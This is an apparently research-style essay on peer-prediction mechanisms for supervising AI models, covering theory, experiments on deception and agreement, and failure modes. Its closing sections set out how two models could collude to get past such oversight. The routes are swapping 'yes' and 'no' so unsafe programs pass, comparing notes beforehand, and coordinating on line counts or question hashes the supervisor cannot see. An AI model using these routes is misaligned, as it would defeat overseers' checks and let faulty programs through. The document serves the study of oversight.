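In 2004 the psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed a method he called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each respondent answers a question and also predicts how the others will answer. As *creating truth telling* (2016) explains, an answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than the respondents predicted. A separate part of the score rewards accurate predictions.

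Suppose a very large number of models judge one program from the example. Models with "no" evidence predict that 38% of the others will answer "no", and models with "yes" evidence predict 22%. An answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to the geometric mean of its predicted shares.

| | If the program is safe | If the program is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Actual share of "no" | 20% | 80% |
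| Average predicted share of "no" | 24% | 34% |
| Score for answering "no" | −0.19 | 0.85 |
| Score for answering "yes" | 0.07 | −1.17 |

A model with "no" evidence still assigns a 69% probability to the program being safe. But its expected score is 0.13 for answering "no" and −0.31 for answering "yes", so it reports its evidence. By its estimate, models with "yes" evidence underestimate how many others will answer "no".

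The method needs many respondents, since Prelec's proof assumes that their number grows without limit, as Kong and Schoenebeck (2016) point out in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*. The proof also shows only that the honest equilibrium earns respondents at least as high a reward as any other, so other equilibria may earn them the same. According to Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, a later version works for small groups but gives the maximum reward to respondents who all repeat one answer.

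Kong and Schoenebeck propose a mechanism that rewards each respondent for agreeing with others who have the same evidence. The group's total reward depends on how much respondents with different evidence disagree, so respondents who all coordinate on one answer lose much of it. But this mechanism also needs more than two respondents.

### Subtracting the matches that would happen anyway

A supervisor with only two models can ask them several questions. Dasgupta and Ghosh designed their mechanism for online workers who label images or grade coursework, and who might skip the work and give every item the same label. In a simple version, A gains a point if its answer matches B's answer to the same question, and loses a point if its answer matches B's answer to a different question, which A has not seen.

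In the program example, honest models both answer "yes" for 58% of programs and both answer "no" for 10%, so they match on 68%. When their answers are about different programs, the answers are independent, and each is "yes" 74% of the time and "no" 26%, so they match with probability 0.74² + 0.26², or about 0.615. An honest model's average score is the difference between the two match rates, about 0.065.

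| What the models do | Matches on the same question | Matches across questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both report their evidence | 0.680 | 0.615 | 0.065 |
| Both always answer "yes" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both answer "yes" at random 74% of the time | 0.615 | 0.615 | 0 |
| A reports its evidence, B always answers "yes" | 0.740 | 0.740 | 0 |

A model whose evidence points to "no" now earns the most on average by answering "no". Given that evidence, B will answer "no" to this question with probability 0.385, compared with 0.26 for other questions. Answering "no" therefore earns an average of 0.385 − 0.26, or about 0.125, while answering "yes" earns 0.615 − 0.74, or about −0.125. A model with "yes" evidence also does best by reporting it, but earns only about 0.044 because a match on the more common answer is less surprising.

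Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that careful, honest work is an equilibrium if everyone who makes an effort is right more than half the time. No other equilibrium gives a higher reward, provided the workers can't tell the questions apart before doing the work. Skipping the work remains an equilibrium, since a worker gains nothing by making an effort if everyone else guesses. But its reward is zero, and it stops being an equilibrium if there is any chance that the comparison answer comes from someone who is reliably honest. Whoever runs the mechanism doesn't have to know who that is. If a trusted reviewer with 80% accuracy supplies one comparison in a hundred, a model that switches from always answering "yes" to reporting honestly raises its average score from zero to 0.00065.

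A supervisor can multiply the scores to make such small differences matter. If careful work is worthwhile only for a reward of at least 1 point, the supervisor has to multiply the honest score of 0.065 by at least 16. The incentive weakens as faults become rarer. If 99% of programs are safe, the honest score falls to 0.007 and the multiplier has to be more than 140.

#### Questions with more than two answers

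Counting only exact matches can be a mistake when some answers resemble each other. A grader who gives an essay 4 out of 5 may reasonably expect other graders to give more 5s than usual, as well as more 4s. Shnayder and colleagues prove that extending Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule to more than two answers makes honesty the highest-scoring strategy if receiving one signal always makes every different signal less likely for the peer. They found that grades from a large online-course platform don't meet this condition.

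Their alternative, called Correlated Agreement, pays for any pair of answers that occurs together more often than chance. For answers i and j, let

Δᵢⱼ = P(i, j) − P(i)P(j),

where P(i, j) is the probability that the two parties see i and j on the same question. The mechanism counts i and j as agreeing if Δᵢⱼ is positive, then subtracts the agreements across questions as before. In the yes/no example, Δ is about 0.032 for matching answers and −0.032 for different ones, so the rule reduces to Dasgupta and Ghosh's.

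Under Correlated Agreement, no strategy scores higher than honesty, and strategies that ignore the evidence score strictly lower. Some dishonest strategies may score the same as honesty. Suppose a model can answer "safe", "minor fault" or "serious fault", and each fault report makes both fault reports more likely from its peer. The mechanism treats the two kinds of fault as interchangeable, so a model has no reason to report which one it found. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) states that, in general, honesty is strictly best if no two answers have the same pattern of positive and negative correlations.

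### Why distorting the evidence cannot raise the score

Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, trace these mechanisms to a single principle. Each party's reward should measure the mutual information between its report and its peer's, which is how much one report reveals about the other. The standard measure is

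I(A; B) = Σ P(a, b) log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))],

where the sum runs over all pairs of reports. It is zero if the reports are independent, because P(a, b) then equals P(a)P(b).

A can base its report on its own evidence and perhaps a coin toss, but not on B's evidence. Changing its evidence before reporting it can therefore discard information about B's evidence but never add any. This is the data-processing inequality.

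Suppose A changes half of its "no" answers to "yes". Matches on the same question rise from 68% to 71%, so a simple reward for matching would encourage the change. But matches between answers to different questions rise more, from about 61.5% to 67.8%. The multi-task score therefore halves, from 0.065 to 0.032, and B loses as much as A even if B is honest.

If the supervisor could measure mutual information exactly, the mechanism would be strategy-proof. In practice the supervisor has to estimate it from the reports, and Kong and Schoenebeck prove their result for an unlimited number of questions. Honest answers also can't score higher than answers that consistently swap "yes" and "no", because swapping loses no information.

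Mutual information measures how much information the reports give about each other, and its formula doesn't include the truth. Honest reports help the supervisor because, in the example, only the program's safety connects the two models' evidence. If both models had the same evidence, they would always match on the same question and score 1 − 0.615, or 0.385. That is about six times the score of two independent models, although the second model would add no information. A model could therefore raise its score by learning to make the same mistakes as its peer.

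### Using peer scores to control actions

Bergemann and colleagues extend peer scoring from what agents report to what they do. An agent's type describes its abilities, preferences and beliefs, including its beliefs about the other agents. The researchers prove that the designer can turn any behaviour the agents are capable of into an equilibrium, provided that no two of an agent's possible types hold the same beliefs about the other agents and that the designer can make rewards as large as necessary.

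The agents report their types, and the mechanism prescribes an action for each. If an agent reports type t and takes the prescribed action, its reward is

Λ[2β(s) − ‖β‖²] − u.

Here β(s) is the probability type t assigns to what the other agents reported, and ‖β‖² is the sum of the squares of all the probabilities type t assigns. The expression in brackets is a quadratic scoring rule, and Λ sets its size. The last term, u, is the satisfaction type t would get from the outcome, and subtracting it cancels an honest agent's own preferences. Any other action brings an infinite penalty.

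Their example can be recast as a decision about whether to launch a program that has a 50% chance of being sound. If it is sound, both agents get a clean test result. If it is flawed, one agent, chosen at random, finds a fault and the other gets a clean result. Both agents always want to launch, but the human wants to launch only if the program is sound. An agent with a clean result assigns probability 2/3 to the other having one too, while an agent that found a fault knows the other has a clean result.

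With Λ = 1, an agent that found a fault expects a score of 1 if it reports the fault and 7/9 if it hides it. An agent that found none expects 5/9 if it says so and 1/3 if it invents a fault. Honest reporting therefore raises the expected score by 2/9 in both cases. The reward also cancels the agents' wish to launch, so both report honestly and launch only if the program is sound.

When types also differ in their preferences, Λ may have to be very large. Suppose lying could bring an agent an advantage worth 1, and two types' beliefs about a yes/no report differ by 10 percentage points. The squared distance between their beliefs is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, so a Λ of 50 is enough to offset the advantage. If the beliefs differ by one percentage point, Λ has to be 5,000. Bergemann and colleagues argue that such large values are more feasible for AI agents than for people, because increasing a reward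 in training need not cost any money.

The condition on beliefs is harder to meet. An agent that wants to sabotage a project and one that wants to help may have identical beliefs about their peers. If they do, no peer score can separate them. The theorem also leaves open whether the agents would settle on the intended equilibrium or another. Bergemann and colleagues present the theorem as a benchmark and suggest looking for mechanisms that depend less on the details of agents' beliefs.

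### What the supervisor and the models must know

The mechanisms differ greatly in what they demand of the supervisor.

| Mechanism | What the parties report | What the supervisor must know | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | An answer | How each answer changes the odds of the peer's answer | A common prior |
| Prelec | An answer and a prediction | Nothing about the prior | A common prior and many parties |
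| Dasgupta and Ghosh | Yes/no answers | That each party is right more than half the time | At least three similar questions |
| Shnayder and colleagues | Answers of any kind | Which pairs of answers go together | At least three similar questions |
| Bergemann and colleagues | A type | Every type's beliefs and preferences | Unlimited rewards |

Some methods reduce these demands. Shnayder and colleagues show that a supervisor with enough questions can learn from the reports which answers tend to occur together, although honesty is then only approximately the best strategy. Bergemann and colleagues note that the designer also doesn't need to know the probabilities when using a separate predicting model, as Qiu and colleagues do.

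With many questions, the supervisor doesn't need to know the prior, but must assume that the questions are alike. Suppose the 90% figure is an average over two equally common kinds of program that the models can tell apart. Simple programs are safe 99% of the time, and complex ones 81%. A model that finds signs of a fault in a simple program expects an honest peer to answer "no" with probability 22%. That is below the 26% average across all programs, so the model expects to lose points by answering "no" and gain them by answering "yes". The supervisor could score the two kinds separately, but only after noticing the distinction.

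The theory also assumes that each party has a single signal and knows nothing about its peer beyond what that signal implies. But suppose A also knows that B always overlooks a certain kind of fault, so when A finds one, it can be sure B will answer "yes". A then scores 1 − 0.74 = 0.26 if it hides the fault by answering "yes", and 0 − 0.26 = −0.26 if it reports the fault by answering "no". This is a serious weakness for scalable oversight, where the most valuable reports are often those that only the more capable model could make.

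The difficulty arises because A has three kinds of evidence but only two possible answers. If A could also answer "a fault that B will miss", that answer would predict B's "yes", and a suitable score could reward it.

### When evidence comes in degrees

Evidence usually has far more than three values. Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, study graders who form a detailed impression of an essay but can only report "high" or "low". In their main example, an impression is the sum of the essay's quality and the grader's error. Both follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The teacher asks graders to report "high" if their impression is above a threshold.

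Suppose the threshold is 0.1 and the teacher pays graders for matching. A grader with an impression of 0.11 should answer "high". But part of that impression is probably error, so the grader expects another grader's impression to exceed 0.1 only 48% of the time and answers "low". When graders near the threshold switch to "low", the effective threshold rises, and graders with slightly better impressions have the same reason to switch. Eventually everyone answers "low". A threshold of exactly 0 is an equilibrium, but any small departure from it starts a similar drift.

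Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule prevents this collapse but gives the teacher no control over the threshold. If the teacher sets it at 1, about 24% of impressions should count as "high". A grader whose impression is exactly 1 expects a peer to answer "low" with probability 0.66, compared with 0.76 for essays in general. "High" is therefore the better answer for this grader, and for graders with impressions slightly below 1. The threshold falls to 0, where graders mark half of the essays "high". The reports still carry information about quality, but "high" no longer means an impression above 1.

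The data-processing inequality doesn't prevent this, because a two-valued report always discards some information and the graders choose what to discard. A supervisor might want a model to answer "unsafe" whenever it estimates more than a 5% chance of a serious fault, but this kind of scoring would make the threshold depend on the distribution of the models' evidence rather than on the supervisor's tolerance for risk.

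Miller and colleagues had already shown that, with coarse reports, some division into grades makes honest reporting an equilibrium if there are only two kinds of product and the designer knows the full distribution of signals. Frongillo and colleagues restore some choice of threshold while requiring the designer to know less. Graders report "low", "medium" or "high" under Correlated Agreement, and the teacher then decides whether "medium" counts as "low" or "high". Adjusting the scoring rule increases the number of stable thresholds, but some that the teacher might want are still unavailable.

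### What opposed interests would add

None of these mechanisms needs opposed parties, so the supervisor doesn't have to create a conflict of interest or measure the models' biases. In the multi-task game, A and B have the same expected score, and each benefits from the other's honesty. But both also benefit from any way to raise the score without examining the programs, and they may do this by basing their answers on some other feature of the questions that both can see.

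Opposed stakes would make some of these schemes less attractive. If A gains when the supervisor hears "yes" and B gains when it hears "no", an agreement to always answer "yes" suits only A. But such stakes also violate the basic theory's assumption that the parties care about their reports only because the reports affect their scores. In the program example, a model with "no" evidence scores about 0.25 more by reporting it than by lying, so it would lie for any outside gain larger than that. For a model with "yes" evidence, the threshold is about 0.09. Miller and colleagues propose multiplying the scores until they outweigh such interests, which requires the supervisor to know roughly how strong the interests are.

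The supervisor could also make the rewards zero-sum. Miller and colleagues do this to balance the budget when there are at least three reviewers. Each reviewer's score is paid by another reviewer, under an arrangement where nobody can influence how much they have to pay. The total is always zero, so the reviewers can't all gain by colluding. Kong and Schoenebeck observe that such a design pays the same in every equilibrium, so it also gives the group no reason to prefer honesty.

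With only two models, this approach removes the incentive altogether. A and B have the same expected score, so rewarding each with the difference between its score and its rival's would give both an average of zero whatever they did. A supervisor who wants rivalry between two models has to give them opposed stakes in the answer and make the peer score large enough to outweigh those stakes.

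## What happened when language models were scored or guided by agreement

The theorems about peer prediction assume parties that maximise their score, which language models may not do. Experiments can show whether such a score favours true answers in practice and whether training on it makes a model more truthful. Most experiments so far use exam questions. The researchers know the right answers but use them only to measure how well the procedure worked.

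### Scoring an answer by what it predicts

Qiu and colleagues give language models three roles. The source is the model that receives the score. The target is another model that has answered the same question. The expert, usually a much smaller model, estimates how likely the target was to give the answer it gave, once without seeing the source's answer and once after seeing it. The source's score is

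log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer).

If the source's answer raises the expert's estimate from 2% to 6%, the score is log 3, or about 1.1. If it lowers the estimate from 2% to 1%, the score is about −0.7. The participants take turns as source and target.

Most answers contained several hundred words of reasoning, so the expert was very unlikely to reproduce one by writing its own. The researchers instead showed it three earlier questions with both models' answers, followed by the new question, and calculated the probability it assigned to the target's actual answer.

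They collected 37,079 questions from 85 domains, including mathematics, medicine, law and general knowledge. To test the score in training, they damaged a Llama model with 8 billion parameters by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. Four copies of Llama, one told to deceive, then answered the questions, and an expert with only 135 million parameters scored the answers. Training the damaged model on 120,000 pairs of high- and low-scoring answers restored most of its lost accuracy. Grades from a judge model worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

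The expert was about 60 times smaller than the model, so it could not have repaired the model with its own knowledge, and the score must have drawn on what the larger models knew. But three of the four participants were honest, and with some experts deception scored better than honesty once half the participants were deceptive. The researchers also trained the model on a fixed set of scored answers, so it could not try new answers and learn which ones fooled the expert. The same training had little effect on an undamaged Llama model.

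#### Why a weaker expert can detect more deception

In another test, Qiu and colleagues told some copies of a model to answer honestly and others to give false but convincing answers. The scores separated the two groups better as the participants became larger relative to the expert, and still separated them when the participants were more than 100 times the expert's size. By contrast, when a small model graded the answers directly, its grades were worse than random guesses if the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times its size.

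The researchers explain this by comparing the expert to a juror who must predict what a defendant (the target) will say, with help from an informant (the source). A knowledgeable juror can work out most of the answer alone, but a less capable one has to rely on the informant. If an honest hint raises the probability a strong expert gives the target's answer from 80% to 84%, the source scores only 0.05. If the same hint raises a weak expert's probability from 20% to 60%, the source scores 1.1. A misleading hint also worsens a weak expert's prediction more, so the gap between the scores of honest and deceptive sources widens.

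The pattern also appeared with participants from different model families, and with a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human ratings. But the results varied with the models used. When the researchers compared an honest and a deceptive copy question by question, the honest one scored higher between 44% and 81% of the time. The highest rate came from an expert almost five times as large as the participants, and the lowest from one less than half their size.

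#### Honest mistakes are harder to detect

A supervisor also needs to tell right answers from honest mistakes. When Qiu and colleagues averaged the results within each domain, the correlation between score and accuracy was 0.66 in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and 0.33 in other domains. It was 0.80 in mathematics alone, close to zero in the humanities, and −0.56 in general knowledge, where higher scores tended to go with lower accuracy. Deception was also easier to detect in scientific subjects, and the researchers suspect this is because models' prior expectations differ less there.

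The correlation between a single answer's score and its correctness depended heavily on the expert's size. The participants in this comparison had between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters.

| Parameters of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Direct grading |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.36 billion | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
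| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

When the expert was about as large as the largest participant, answers with higher scores were more likely to be wrong. The researchers point out that correlations with a yes/no outcome tend to be low even for a good score, but that doesn't explain a negative correlation. A supervisor with a capable and trustworthy model would therefore do better to have it grade the answers.

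Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing the expert by testing several on tasks with known answers. Their theory also provides a reward for accurate predictions, which could keep the expert honest. They did not use this reward in their experiments and relied instead on small models being unlikely to deceive.

### From matching to a payment for information

*The Consensus Game* (Jacob, Shen and colleagues, 2023) had earlier used a simpler reward. A language model can answer a question or judge whether a given answer is correct, and the two methods often give different results. The game reconciles them. A random draw determines whether a "generator" is instructed to pick a correct or an incorrect answer from a list. A "discriminator" sees only the answer and guesses which instruction the generator received. Both receive a reward of 1 if the guess is right.

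This game has the same weakness as rewarding two models for matching. If the question is where Barack Obama was born, both roles get the full reward by treating "Nairobi" as correct and "Honolulu" as incorrect. Jacob and colleagues therefore penalize both roles for moving far from the model's original answers. The penalty discourages arbitrary agreements, but it also makes the result depend on how the model already tended to answer.

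On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the game raised the accuracy of a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model from 41.7% to 45.1%. It raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter version from 30.4% to 39.9%, but asking that model to judge each answer, without the game, gave 40.4%. On school mathematics, the game did about as well as a majority vote among the model's own attempts.

#### Peer Elicitation Games

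In *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) replaced the reward for matching with a form of peer prediction. One model answers questions, and three discriminators independently label each answer right or wrong. For each pair of discriminators, the mechanism divides the questions into two groups. In each group, it counts how often both say "right" (a), only the first does (b), only the second does (c) and neither does (d). It then calculates ad − bc for each group and multiplies the two results to get the reward.

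Suppose each group has four questions, and two discriminators agree that two answers are right and two are wrong. Then ad − bc is 2 × 2 − 0 × 0 = 4 in each group, and the reward is 16. If they instead call every answer right, they still agree every time, but b, c and d are all zero, so the reward is zero. With only two labels, ad − bc measures the same association as Δ in Correlated Agreement.

All the models had about 7 billion parameters. An algorithm adjusted the probabilities of their labels over ten rounds without retraining the models. The table gives accuracy on two school science tests (ARC), MMLU and the graduate-level science exam GPQA. The alternatives include the method from *The Consensus Game*.

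| Test | Best single discriminator before the game | Majority vote with the best alternative method | Majority vote after the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 90.4% | 88.6% | 91.8% |
| ARC-Challenge | 82.9% | 78.0% | 87.0% |
| MMLU | 62.7% | 60.0% | 70.7% |
| GPQA | 17.4% | 18.1% | 22.5% |

The discriminators seem to have pooled some of their knowledge. On MMLU they began at 42%, 46% and 63%, and all three ended between 68% and 69%, above the best starting score. But on GPQA the group still scored below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options.

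The honesty guarantee assumes that the models' errors are independent given the true answer. Chen and colleagues argue that this holds naturally because the models process each question separately. But two models that have learned the same mistake will both make it, even when they work separately. One discriminator was the same Qwen model that wrote the answers, and another was also built on a Qwen model.

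The proof that the game settles on honest labels also assumes that the models stay close to truthful behaviour throughout. The experiment therefore offers little evidence about models that start out dishonest. Chen and colleagues tested only factual questions.

### Training a model on its own majority vote

Training gives a model more opportunity to exploit a reward for agreement. In one common method, a model answers the same question many times and is rewarded for each answer that matches the most frequent one. This is the matching game again, except that the model's answers are compared with each other instead of with answers from its peers.

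The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that this training can improve a model at first and then make it collapse. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) reports that the reward approaches its maximum while accuracy falls, often until the model gives the same answer to every problem. Training can therefore produce the equivalent of always answering "yes", even without any planned cheating.

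Ding traces the collapse to the parameters that different problems share. A change that favours one answer can spread across problems and grow, as long as the model is still uncertain about many of them. In Ding's mathematical model, doubling the strength of this link between problems cuts the number of problems needed for a collapse to about a quarter. In a small neural network, removing the direction of change that the problems shared prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. Simulated models that were confident from the start did not collapse.

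Some evidence also suggests that majority votes can be a good substitute for true answers. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) compares how training changes five models under each kind of reward. The changes from majority votes resembled those from true answers about as closely as two independent sets of changes from true answers resembled each other. A question's own reward accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question, so a single wrong vote did little harm.

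The two findings are compatible. Over many questions, mistakes that push the model in different directions largely cancel out, but those that push it in the same direction add up. Using other models as peers may help, because they don't share all of the model's habits. In an experiment from *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), training a model on solutions that agreed with a panel of other models raised its score on a mathematics test by 4.5 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points for training on its own majority vote and 5.5 for training on the true answers. On two other tests, training on either kind of agreement slightly lowered the model's score.

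### Discussing until the models agree

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) guided models towards agreement through discussion instead of scoring them for it. They paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. They selected 620 multiple-choice questions on which the two models in a pair disagreed and one was right, drawing them from three expert-level exams (GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam).

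In each of up to five turns, each model reads the other's answer and reasoning, lists the points where they conflict, and decides which model has the better argument on each. The aim is to find the crux, the premise or step that leads them to different answers. Each model then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. Finally, a weaker model, GPT-4o-mini or Gemma-3-4B, reads their positions and acts as judge. For comparison, the researchers ran debates in which both models had to defend their first answers for five rounds.

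| Method | GPT-4o and Claude | GLM and Kimi | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Judge reads separate arguments from both models | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Discussion | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Better model's first answer | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Discussion beat debate by 12.9 points on average. With debate, the judge did no better than tossing a coin between the two models' answers, which would have given 50%. But discussion was not clearly better than simpler methods. GPT-4o and Claude helped the judge more by arguing separately than through discussion, and always trusting the better model in each pair would have worked slightly better too.

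But a supervisor may not know which model is better, so Jiang and colleagues repeated the experiment with samples in which each model started out right about half the time. On GPQA and SuperGPQA, discussion led to the right answer in 60% to 77% of cases, compared with about 50% from always following the same model. On Humanity's Last Exam, discussion led to the right answer in only 34% to 52% of cases.

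Discussion also helped weak judges most. For GPT-4o and Claude, it beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judges. With stronger judges, debate was better by about 3 points.

#### The agreement trap

Jiang and colleagues call the result a truth-consensus when both models end up with the right answer, and an agreement trap when the model that was right gives up its answer and both end up with the wrong one. The models still disagreed after the last turn in only 2 of 367 discussions between GPT-4o and Claude, and 10 of 252 between GLM and Kimi.

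When the models agreed, the judge accepted their answer at least 99.5% of the time, so we can estimate from its errors how often they agreed on a wrong answer. The reported accuracies imply that this happened about 40% of the time with GPT-4o and Claude and about 30% with GLM and Kimi. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-4o and Claude agreed on the wrong answer about 60% of the time, even though one of them had always started with the right one.

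The researchers also recorded how often each model changed its answer during a turn. We can use their figures to calculate how often it abandoned right answers and how often it abandoned wrong ones.

| Model | Gave up a right answer | Gave up a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 49% |
| GLM-4.6 | 59% | 69% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 27% | 48% |

GPT-4o nearly always adopted the other model's answer, whether or not its own was right. Claude kept its own answer more often but was hardly better at telling when to change it. Kimi was the best at this, which helps explain why its discussions with GLM went better. The models also often reported high confidence when they kept or adopted a wrong answer, so the judge could not have relied on their confidence to spot these errors. Telling the models to resist or seek agreement made almost no difference to accuracy.

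This experiment left out every question on which both models started with the same answer, so the real rate of false agreement could be higher or lower. If both models start with the same wrong answer, they have nothing to discuss. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the models sincerely try to find the truth, and they acknowledge that a dishonest model would undermine discussion as well as debate.

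### Discussion compared with a vote

A supervisor with more than two models could skip the discussion and take a vote. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared the two approaches. Its "debate" is a discussion in which models see each other's answers and may revise their own, rather than a contest between opposed sides. Five copies of the same model answered questions from seven tests, then either voted immediately or discussed their answers for several rounds before voting.

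| Model | One copy | Best form of discussion | Immediate vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

Longer discussions usually lowered accuracy. When every copy of Qwen could see all the others' answers, average accuracy fell from 73.8% after two rounds to 70.5% after five. On two tests with a larger Qwen model, voting was at least as good as any form of discussion.

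Choi and colleagues explain this with a model of how beliefs change. In the model, each participant's belief is an urn containing, for example, 6 balls for the right answer and 4 for a wrong one. The participant draws its answer from the urn, so it is right 60% of the time. After hearing five answers, it adds a ball for each. On average, 3 of the 5 answers are right, so the urn then contains 9 balls for the right answer and 6 for the wrong one, which is still 60%. A particular discussion may move the group towards the truth or away from it, but each participant's expected accuracy stays the same, a property that makes the process a martingale. The copies' average accuracy did remain nearly constant from round to round.

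The argument assumes that every answer has the same influence, however good the reasoning behind it. If right answers come with better arguments and the models can recognize them, discussion should improve accuracy. Choi and colleagues measured the room for improvement by locking each copy's answer as soon as it was right, which raised accuracy from about 71% to 83% after five rounds. But this requires knowing the right answer in advance. When they used the majority's answer as a guide instead, accuracy rose to about 76%, slightly below a vote without any discussion.

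Discussion may help more when the participants know different things. In one test, the researchers gave copies of Qwen different roles, such as doctor and psychologist. On medical questions, the best discussion then reached 84.2%, compared with 82.4% for a vote, although voting remained better on mathematics. Different knowledge may also explain why discussion beat a coin toss in most of the experiments by Jiang and colleagues, who used different models and made them address each point of conflict. With only two models, a vote on any dispute would have been a tie.

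### Opposed aims remain untested

None of these experiments trained two models to pursue strongly opposed aims on questions that nobody can check. The deceptive models that Qiu and colleagues studied had no rival with a stake in the opposite answer. The discriminators in Peer Elicitation Games had no stake in which answers were right, and the models in the discussion experiments aimed to help each other. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether final-offer arbitration or coupled rewards would work, because those mechanisms rely on a conflict of interest.

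Exam questions are also easier to supervise than the questions people most need help with, because experts have settled the answers and different models may have learned them from the same textbooks. Even so, Peer Elicitation Games did worse than guessing on GPQA, and false agreement in discussion was most common on Humanity's Last Exam. The models tested were far weaker than the best ones available in late 2026. Those newer models might find these exams easy but would face the same difficulty with harder questions.

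Researchers could test something closer to the real problem by planting 70 faults in a large program and using a reviewer who would find only 40 of them. They could train one model to push the reported number of faults up and another to push it down. If the models settled near 70, the mechanism would have recovered something the reviewer could not see, but if they settled near 40, they would only have learned to predict the reviewer.

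## Where collusion defeats the mechanisms

In an equilibrium, no party gains by changing its strategy alone, but two parties may both gain by changing theirs together. Parties collude when they coordinate on reports that give them higher payoffs than honest reports would, or that serve a shared aim. Theorists have worked out in some detail what AI models could achieve by colluding, but whether they would collude is a separate question. A mechanism that relies only on the parties' reports can't rule out collusion.

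### Swapping "yes" and "no"

Two models could agree to report the opposite of whatever they find, and their multi-task score would stay the same. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that every mechanism designed without knowledge of the common prior has a similar weakness, whatever reports it collects and however it rewards the parties.

The proof compares two worlds that mirror each other, such as one where 90% of programs are safe and one where 90% are unsafe. Models that swap their answers in the mostly safe world send the supervisor the same reports as honest models in the mostly unsafe world, so they earn the same. This also holds with the two worlds switched.

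Suppose a mechanism always rewarded honesty more than swapping. In the mostly safe world, honesty would then earn more than swapping, which earns the same as honesty in the mostly unsafe world. So honesty would earn more in the mostly safe world than in the mostly unsafe one. By the same reasoning, honesty would also earn more in the mostly unsafe world. Both can't be true, so in at least one of the two worlds, swapping earns the group at least as much as honesty. With more than two possible answers, the argument uses a longer loop of worlds.

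A supervisor can often detect the swap with a little outside knowledge. One who knows that most programs are safe would be suspicious if the models called 74% of them unsafe. Kong and Schoenebeck consider such schemes unnatural and risky, since all the parties have to coordinate closely. Shnayder and colleagues add that swapping brings no benefit over honesty, so models that care only about their scores have nothing to gain from it. But two models that both wanted unsafe programs to pass could swap their answers without losing any reward.

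### Comparing notes before answering

Peer prediction gives a model a reason to be honest only because the model's evidence helps it predict its peer's answer. Once the model knows that answer, its evidence gives it no further information about its reward.

Jurca and Faltings (2009), in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, prove that if the parties can confer after seeing their evidence, no payment rule makes honesty strictly best. Suppose A learns that B will answer "yes". For honesty to be strictly best, A's payment for "yes" would have to be larger than the payment for "no" when A's evidence points to "yes", and smaller when it points to "no". But the payments depend only on the reports, not on A's evidence, so they can't meet both conditions.

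This holds for any number of parties, even if all the others are honest. The rule could reward A equally for both answers, but then A would have no reason to be honest or even to examine the program. So a supervisor can't let two models discuss a question, as Jiang and colleagues did, and then rely on peer prediction to keep their answers honest.

### Agreeing on something easier than the truth

Models that can't communicate can still coordinate on something they both see. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, give the example of students who grade one another's essays. The students can base their grades on features they notice at a glance, such as length, formatting or the number of grammatical mistakes, even though these may not indicate quality.

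Dasgupta and Ghosh's multi-task rule removes the reward for always giving the same answer, but it can fail if the parties can tell the questions apart without doing the work. Suppose both models answer "yes" if a program has an even number of lines and "no" otherwise. They always match on the same program and match half the time on different programs, so their average score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Honest models score only about 0.065 in the standard example, where 90% of programs are safe.

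| What both models do | Matches on the same question | Matches across questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report evidence that is right 80% of the time | 0.680 | 0.615 | 0.065 |
| Report evidence that is always right | 1 | 0.820 | 0.180 |
| Use a shared feature that gives "yes" 74% of the time | 1 | 0.615 | 0.385 |
| Use a shared feature that gives "yes" 50% of the time | 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

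Two models that both count lines score higher than two that know exactly which programs are safe and report it. Models that always match score 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of "yes" answers. This is highest when p is one half, as it is when they count lines. Counting lines is also an equilibrium, because if B does it, A scores 0.5 by doing the same and zero by reporting its evidence.

A supervisor who expects "no" for about a quarter of the programs might notice that the models answer "no" for half. But the models could base their answers on a feature that produces the expected share and still score about six times as much as honest ones. Shnayder and colleagues present the questions to each party in a random order, which stops the parties from coordinating on a question's position but not on its content. As Gao and colleagues point out, the parties could also hash each question's description,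 using a fixed formula to turn the text into an apparently random number, and base their answers on that number. A supervisor who didn't know the formula would see no pattern in the answers.

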